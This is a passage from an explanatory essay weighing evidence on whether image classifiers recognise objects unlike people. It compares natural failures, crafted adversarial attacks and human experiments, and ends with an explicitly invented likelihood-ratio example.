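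The measure works poorly when accuracies are far apart. A viewer who is right 99% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time can reach a κ of at most about 0.05, however similar their errors are, because the first makes so few. Comparing networks with people who have unlimited time would therefore show almost nothing, so Ollikka and colleagues used the 40-millisecond group instead. They combined its 12 members into four sets of three, so that each set had seen every rotated picture once, and compared the sets with the five vision-only networks.

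The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's (*p* = 0.0004). The test compared 10 pairs of networks with 20 pairs of a network and a human set. The same five networks and four human sets recur across these pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger than the test implies. The selection of pictures also increases the networks' agreement. If two otherwise unrelated networks both scored 80% on one half of the pictures and 54% on the other, this split alone would give them a κ of roughly 0.08.

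A low κ between people and networks could also come from noise. A person who has seen a picture for 40 milliseconds often has to guess, and no machine could predict which guesses will be wrong. Ollikka and colleagues remark that people's errors were less predictable overall than the networks'. Agreement among people limits how well any network could match them. The result still supports a difference in errors, since the networks' mistakes cluster on particular pictures that people found no harder than others.

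They then looked at individual pictures to explain their results. All the networks labeled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people did not make this mistake. The networks correctly identified a jellyfish, but most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds chose "lampshade". Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. This claim about how recognition works rests on a handful of pictures chosen after the results were in. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would vary the surface of a 3D object independently of its shape.

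People's improvement with longer viewing may also reflect feedback in the visual system. Signals seem to travel mainly forward for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, and later stages then begin to influence earlier ones. The checkerboard is thought to interrupt this feedback. The vision-only networks tested run their layers once, so they gain nothing from a longer look. But people may also just need time to collect a clearer signal or to move their eyes across the object. Eye movements can explain only part of the improvement, since people already did much better at 150 milliseconds than at 40. In the condition without a time limit, people were also seeing the pictures for the second time, and the labels were visible from the start. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the second viewing mattered little because the task was so easy.

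### Where human recognition is abrupt or limited

Ullman and colleagues (2016) found that people, like the networks in the one-pixel failures, can abruptly stop recognising an object after a small change to the image. They cropped photographs step by step to find the smallest piece that people still recognised. People can identify an airplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but fail on a slightly smaller patch. Funke and colleagues report that the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average between the smallest recognisable crops and slightly reduced ones, while the corresponding fall for machines was 0.14.

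Ullman and colleagues saw a fundamental difference here, with people relying on discrete features and networks' accuracy declining gradually. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead used the smallest crops that a network could recognise, its accuracy dropped as sharply as people's had. Firestone uses this as his example of adapting the task to people and networks separately. The two still depend on different pieces of a picture, but he considers this a less fundamental difference than the one Ullman and colleagues had claimed.

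In a follow-up on networks, *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix compared crops that differed by a single row or column of pixels. Networks often classified one correctly and the other wrongly. People also fail abruptly, but they do so when a crop shows barely enough of the object to recognize, while networks can fail on larger crops that show much more of it.

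Testing people fairly on shifted objects is difficult because a person who notices a displaced object looks at it, which brings it back to the centre of vision. Some earlier experiments found that people tolerate displacement almost completely, and others found no tolerance at all. Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2021) tracked people's eyes to control where a picture fell on the retina. People learned unfamiliar objects at one place and still recognised them well up to 18 degrees of visual angle away. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) Convolutional networks could give similar answers if the researchers first trained them on other objects in many positions, or added global average pooling.

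Human recognition is also limited by time. In a 1985 experiment that Ollikka and colleagues cite, the time people took to name sketches of everyday objects grew in proportion to how far the sketch was turned from upright. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, flashed photographs for different lengths of time and used the viewing time people needed to recognise the object as a general measure of a picture's difficulty. By this measure, both ImageNet and ObjectNet contained few hard pictures, and the accuracy of most networks fell steeply as the required time increased. Photographs that are hard for people are therefore, to some extent, also hard for networks, as the ratings of the rebuilt ImageNet test set had already suggested, though people can overcome the difficulty if they are allowed to look longer.

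### Errors as the pictures become more unusual

Researchers can also compare errors on a scale of how difficult images are for people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used an existing set of photographs in 16 broad categories. Other researchers had blurred the photographs, added noise, lowered the contrast or altered them in other ways, and had tested people on them in a laboratory. Blur and noise settings have no common unit, so Xu and colleagues placed each kind and strength of distortion on a scale according to how much it lowered human accuracy.

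They first converted each accuracy *a* into ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), because accuracies bunch up near 100%. Their score is

Δ = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

On undistorted photographs, the converted accuracies average about 2.14 (89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers human accuracy to 80% has a converted value of 1.39, about 2.7 standard deviations below that average, so its score is about −2.7. The images fell into four groups by score, from nearly undistorted to so distorted that people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out when they ranked the models, because people who are all guessing have no error pattern to compare. Earlier averages that included such images contained values near zero, however similar the network really was to people.

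They tested 31 models on the two middle groups with two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two viewers chose the same wrong label for pictures that both got wrong, again corrected for chance. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the model resembles a person as closely as another person does.

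On moderately distorted pictures, convolutional networks and vision-language models resembled people more than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. On severely distorted pictures, vision-language models and transformers resembled people about equally, and convolutional networks resembled them less, with an error consistency close to zero under strong blur and strong noise. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. These results are the most direct support for the middle version of the unlike-human claim, and the human baseline makes them stronger evidence than the comparison at 40 milliseconds.

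Xu and colleagues explain the reversal in terms of texture. In a slightly degraded photograph, texture and shape usually still indicate the same class, so a network that relies on texture can succeed and fail on the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Once fine detail is gone, their successes and failures no longer match. This explanation fits the results, but Xu and colleagues did not manipulate texture and shape separately, and they say that the differences between the families could come from training as much as from architecture. The families are also not cleanly separated, because EfficientNet, a convolutional network, is counted among the vision transformers. It also had more training data than the others in its group.

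The same data include rotated photographs, which allow a rough comparison between people and the networks in the rotation tests of Engstrom and colleagues. People's accuracy on photographs rotated by 90 degrees did not differ significantly from their accuracy on upright ones, but their accuracy on upside-down photographs did. Only four people took part in each condition, and they chose among 16 categories, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000. Still, it is reasonable to assume that the 30-degree tilts that lowered a ResNet50's accuracy by 13 points on average would lower people's accuracy very little.

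All the vision-language models in this comparison were versions of CLIP or BLIP, a similar early model, so the comparison doesn't show whether models that match people's accuracy also make the same errors. The rotated objects don't show this either, because Gemini 1.5 Flash missed only about two of those 96 pictures and unhurried people missed about one in a hundred, which leaves almost no errors to compare. A useful test would need pictures hard enough that both people and models make mistakes. The scale of Xu and colleagues could be used to choose them by how hard they are for people, without first running a classifier.

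## Whether natural failures are stronger evidence than crafted attacks

A network may fail on natural images or crafted attacks because its vision works differently from people's, or because it uses much the same features as people and is less reliable. A failure is stronger evidence for the first explanation when a network with a different kind of vision would produce it much more often than one that is only less reliable.

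### The case for natural failures

An attacker can use a network's gradient to find image changes that fool it, but nobody can do this with a brain, so comparing attacked networks with unattacked people favours the people. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological vision may have similar weaknesses, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. If so, they may remain hidden because it is so difficult to search for images that fool a particular observer. Shifting every photograph by one pixel requires no gradient, so people and networks can be given the same test.

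Researchers can also measure how often natural failures happen. Moving the cropping window by one pixel changed 5% to 14% of answers in the networks of 2018, and researchers could measure the same rate in people by showing them the same pairs of pictures. The success rate of a pixel attack depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the network. Szegedy and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried, but that result is little help in estimating how often images like the altered ones occur.

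A third advantage of natural failures is that people see the same kinds of images in everyday life. Everyone sees dogs off-centre and chairs from above, so anything that recognises objects as people do should cope with these views. Pixel attacks often make changes that people cannot see. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that the change is often too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it. If people don't react because of the limits of the eye or the screen, that is no evidence about how they recognise objects. Slightly rotating or rescaling an attacked image also usually restores the correct label, so a camera would rarely capture one that the classifier still gets wrong.

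### Search, sampling and skill

Critics can answer that some natural failures are also found by searching. Filtering a large pool of photographs, as was done for ImageNet-A, would turn up misclassified ones for almost any imperfect classifier, so their existence proves little. The objection is weaker against the finding that some networks not used in the filtering did just as badly on them. It does not apply to ObjectNet or the video frames, because people chose those pictures with little or no reference to a classifier. The search argument therefore favours those collections over filtered ones, and it gives filtered photographs no clear advantage over crafted attacks.

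A different objection applies to one-pixel flips, because aliasing can cause them even in a network whose features resemble people's. Sampling is part of how a network processes images, so the flips still support the claim that networks process images unlike people, but a difference that fixing the sampling can largely remove is much less interesting. Stable networks also misclassify photographs, so sampling defects explain only part of the failures, and this is a better argument for the claim.

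An error can also mean lower skill at the same task. A beginner at birdwatching misnames more birds than an expert without having a different kind of vision, but the beginner's mistakes should mostly concern birds that experts also find difficult. By contrast, networks failed on particular rotated objects that people found no harder than the others, and on strongly blurred or noisy photographs convolutional networks' errors were almost unrelated to people's. Without measurements of people and networks on the same images, a natural failure could still reflect lower skill.

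The skill explanation is also gaining support as models improve on ImageNet-A and on rotated objects. But these gains have not made models resistant to crafted attacks. If attacks exploited only a lack of skill, they should have become harder as models improved.

### What a crafted image can test

An attacked image differs from its original only in the attacker's change, so researchers can use the pair in a controlled experiment on a network or a brain. A misclassified photograph from the web has no matching original to serve as a control. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* uses attacked images this way, comparing a network's responses with those of the human brain.

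The most informative experiment of this sort is by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

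E stands for the average over images. The feature is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a faint, fine-grained pattern is 0.01 stronger than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 weaker in pictures of dogs, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Added up over thousands of pixels, this difference could separate the classes very well. But changing each pixel by 0.02, which nobody would notice, would turn the dog's pattern into the cat's. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so nothing in the training favors ears and tails over the pattern.

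To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture until an ordinary classifier gave it a different label, then stored the picture under that label. To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a restricted version of ImageNet |
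|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong label drawn at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labeled "cat" in training, a network that relies on visible features will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned mostly from the invisible changes, even though the visible features also predicted the training labels well. With random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features that the alteration strengthened slightly.

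This also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, and attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. But not every attack relies on such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that do not transfer between networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier.

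Ilyas and colleagues therefore provide direct evidence for the strongest version of the claim that classifiers are unlike humans, which is that they use different features. No collection of misnamed photographs could provide this evidence. But they attribute the difference more to the data than to convolution. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly attack-resistant classifier.

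### Artefacts or real patterns

Those invisible features may be properties of cats and dogs, or they may come from the way the pictures reached the network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green. Goodman found no formal reason for preferring "green" and concluded that people prefer it because they have always classified things that way. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped human perception to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust our perception.

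Quine's reply justifies trusting the features that people notice, but it gives no reason to reject others that predict equally well. Buckner suggests that a network might detect patterns that humans cannot perceive but that are as real as greenness. A network that relied on such patterns would differ from people without being mistaken.

The features may instead be artefacts, like a lens flare in a photograph. The flare carries information about where the sun was, but it is not a property of the landscape. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts in deep networks before they can tell the two kinds of feature apart.

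Predictive success cannot settle the matter, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, cite an extreme case in which researchers added a pixel to CIFAR-10 images that identified their class. Networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored everything else, though it was useless outside that collection. The faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues transfer between networks and to new pictures from the same collection, so they are not accidents of a single training run. They might still predict nothing in photographs collected another way.

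The difference between networks and humans could mean that networks detect real patterns that people don't, or that they have learned artefacts of how one dataset was collected. The second explanation also fits many natural failures, such as those caused by the link that networks learned between snow and shovels.

### People shown crafted images

The argument from crafted attacks assumes that people would not give the same answers as the network, and for years few researchers checked this. Zhou and Firestone showed people images from five sources, told them that a machine had labeled each image, and asked them to guess the label. One experiment used 48 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. For each image, people chose between the network's label and a label drawn from the other 47 images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by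 chance, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

They also did better than chance when choosing from all 48 labels at once, when matching labels to images resembling television static, and when the attacker had altered only a patch in the corner of a photograph. Zhou and Firestone propose that networks cannot distinguish between looking like something and being it. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but a classifier must choose a label from its list.

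Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed these data and objected to how the results were counted. In the experiment with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone counted anyone who matched the network on two of 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one, as agreeing with it. By that rule, 88% to 90% of participants agreed with the network, but so would 45% of blindfolded participants. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half the images.

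Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. For each of ten fooling images, participants chose between the network's label and three others that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network called an image containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano with more than 99% confidence, and participants chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was 49.8% when the other labels were drawn at random from the original set. On static-like images that the team generated, agreement was at chance. On images that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, a randomly chosen network and person agreed only about 10% of the time in the version with similar-looking labels.

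This critique has a selection problem of its own. The researchers picked the competing labels because they looked plausible, so a person who saw exactly what the network responded to might still choose one of them, such as "lighter". The network's 99% confidence also results from selection, because the evolutionary search kept only images that scored highly. The two sets of results are compatible if people can see some of what drives the network's answer, such as a colour or a repeated shape, but would not use it to tell a volcano from a table lamp.

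Other tests altered ordinary photographs slightly and measured whether people's answers moved in the same direction as a network's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that attacks which transfer strongly between networks also influence people who see the picture for only about 60 to 70 milliseconds. The effect was small. According to Dujmović and colleagues, human accuracy dropped by less than ten percentage points, while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone observe that the attack was partly tailored to people, because it took account of the early stages of human vision.

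Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, likewise report that subtle alterations affect people as well as networks. These results make it harder to claim that only machines respond to attacks. Still, a change that alters a few human answers can reverse nearly all of a network's.

The argument from eyesight also has limits. Dujmović and colleagues point out that changing an object's colours or pose can make a network fail, even though people see those changes clearly. They conclude that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore. Their examples, some from attacks and some from ordinary variation, are useful because the changes are visible.

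### Whether attacks and errors in noise have one cause

The contrast between natural and crafted failures would be weaker if both came from the same errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this is true of pixel attacks and errors on noisy images. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier makes errors in some region of that space. Random noise sometimes moves an image into that region, while an attacker looks for the point in the region nearest to the original image.

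Suppose that the region's edge near a photograph is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance *d* from the photograph to the nearest error is

*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Noise with σ = 0.1 that causes errors 1% of the time therefore implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of an image with *n* pixel values is at a distance of σ√*n*. For CIFAR-10, *n* is 3,072 and this distance is 5.54, about 24 times as far as the error.

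Random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so only a small part of it points towards the error, whereas an attacker puts the whole change in that direction. The large gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between random and crafted changes therefore doesn't require small, isolated pockets of error. Ford and colleagues measured real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the results for most test images were close to those expected if the edge of the error region were flat.

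They also use a theorem that needs no assumption about the classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of a photograph wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies to any fixed rule for naming pictures, so it would apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. If such a person misnamed 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies would lie within 0.23 of a picture the person misnames. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values, a change of that size is about one step per value on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

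The theorem doesn't prove that clean photographs have invisible attacks for humans, because people's answers vary and the theorem concerns pictures that are already noisy. But it does make a nearby error much less surprising. By this argument, a pixel attack adds little evidence beyond the fact that a network makes errors in noise, and it is better to compare networks' errors on noisy pictures with people's.

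The common cause doesn't explain every natural failure. Training against pixel attacks made networks better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling some other changes. On CIFAR-10 pictures with severely altered contrast, an attack-resistant network got about 55% right, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. The training also didn't protect networks against rotations.

Ford and colleagues also describe a failure that fits neither side of the contrast well. An Inception-v3 trained on noisy pictures got 57% of heavily noisy ImageNet pictures right when software added the noise directly, but only 10% on a published version of the same test stored as compressed JPEG files. Nobody had searched for a harmful change, so the failure was natural. But people can hardly see the effect of the compression, and the limits of human eyesight could explain the failure away as easily as they could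 a pixel attack.

### Attack-resistant classifiers and human categories

If sensitivity to pixel attacks were the main difference between networks and people, networks without it should categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers. They used a search to adjust an image generator's inputs until two of the classifiers confidently gave the picture different labels, such as "golden retriever" and "container ship". This produced 1,008 pictures of object-like forms. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per picture.

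Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because people chose between the two classifiers' answers and so always agreed with exactly one of them. The design could still have revealed a classifier whose judgments matched people's, since such a classifier would have scored 86% to 88% in a simulation, but none of the four did much better than the others.

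The classifiers matched more choices, 65% to 72%, on pictures that the search had aimed at other models. Aiming the search at a particular classifier therefore lowered its match rate by about 15 to 20 points. As Kriegeskorte's suggestion implies, nobody can aim the same search at a particular person.

Seventeen further attack-resistant classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other on 81.3% and pairs of classifiers on 67.2%. On these pictures, the classifiers agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, which is some evidence against the idea that all networks share one alien way of seeing. But the search had selected pictures on which classifiers disagreed, without selecting for disagreement among people. This lowered the agreement between classifiers and probably widened their gap with people. Among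 the seventeen, the classifiers that were more resistant to attack did not agree more closely with people.

In a second 2026 study, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They generated images by adjusting random static until a classifier gave each one a label with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which these images varied, using a measure that runs from 1 to the number of pixel values.

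The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while natural photographs of a class varied in about 10. On ImageNet, the images for a ResNet-50 varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with roughly 20 for natural photographs. This means that almost any picture of static has another picture near it that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

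The connection to attacks is geometric. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random CIFAR-sized images are an average squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512 apart. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues show that a random image is at a squared distance of about 500 from a set with few dimensions, but only about 50 from one that extends in every direction. A class that extends so widely is close to everything, including photographs of other classes. Across 18 networks, the more attack-resistant ones had classes with fewer dimensions. The classes of the most resistant network still had around 250 dimensions, but people could recognise the images from the search for a few of them, such as horse and deer.

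The comparison with people is looser than these figures suggest. It uses only natural photographs to represent what people would call a cat, but a person would also accept drawings of cats and cats with noise added in any direction. The classifier also has no way to reject static. The study is good evidence that networks confidently accept vast numbers of images that people would reject, but weaker evidence about how networks and people sort images that both would label.

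### A worked example with invented probabilities

A standard way to weigh evidence between two hypotheses is to divide its probability under the first by its probability under the second. Suppose the first hypothesis, "unlike", is that networks recognise objects in a different way from people. The second, "less reliable", is that they use similar features but make more mistakes, including some due to engineering faults such as aliasing. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds in favour of "unlike" by five, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

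The ratio shrinks when someone has searched for the failure. Suppose a network would misname 10% of photographs that people find easy if "unlike" were true and 2% if "less reliable" were true. If it misnames each of *N* photographs independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Photographs tried | Chance of a failure if "unlike" | Chance of a failure if "less reliable" | Ratio |
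|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 |

Showing a single failure after trying 1,000 photographs provides almost no evidence, but reporting the total number of failures provides a lot, because 100 would fit the first hypothesis and 20 would fit the second. This is the main reason to prefer natural failures with a known rate.

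The same reasoning applies to four typical pieces of evidence. The probabilities assume that a researcher searched for each result in the way described earlier.

| Evidence | Probability if "unlike" | Probability if "less reliable" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shifts flip some labels | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A large pool contains a clear photograph that the network gets wrong | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |
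| Networks fail on many odd poses that people recognise almost perfectly | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Invisible pixel changes fool the network | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |

A prediction that flips when the image shifts by one pixel is weak evidence that a network lacks human-like features, because a network with those features and a coarse stride would probably flip too. A photograph filtered for misclassification is the weakest evidence, because a large enough pool would contain one whether or not the network had human-like features. The pixel attack is only slightly stronger evidence than the flip, on the argument that a few errors on noisy images are enough to put an error close to the original image. Odd poses are the strongest evidence, because the experiment tested people on the same pictures and they could see the poses clearly.

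From even odds, the odd-pose evidence alone would raise the probability of "unlike" to 75%. Multiplying all four likelihood ratios gives odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%, but this is valid only if the results are independent given each hypothesis.

These ratios are easy to dispute. If a network fails on an upturned chair only because its training photographs show chairs upright, a "less reliable" network would fail too. Raising the probability of that failure under "less reliable" from 20% to 50% lowers the ratio for odd poses to 1.2, below the pixel attack's. A follow-up experiment can also make a crafted attack stronger evidence. If the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues has a probability of 60% under "unlike" and 15% under "less reliable", its ratio is 4, higher than that of any natural failure in the table. Repeating the odd-pose test on ten networks trained on the same ImageNet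 photographs would not multiply the odds by 3 ten times, because the same gaps in those photographs would affect all ten.
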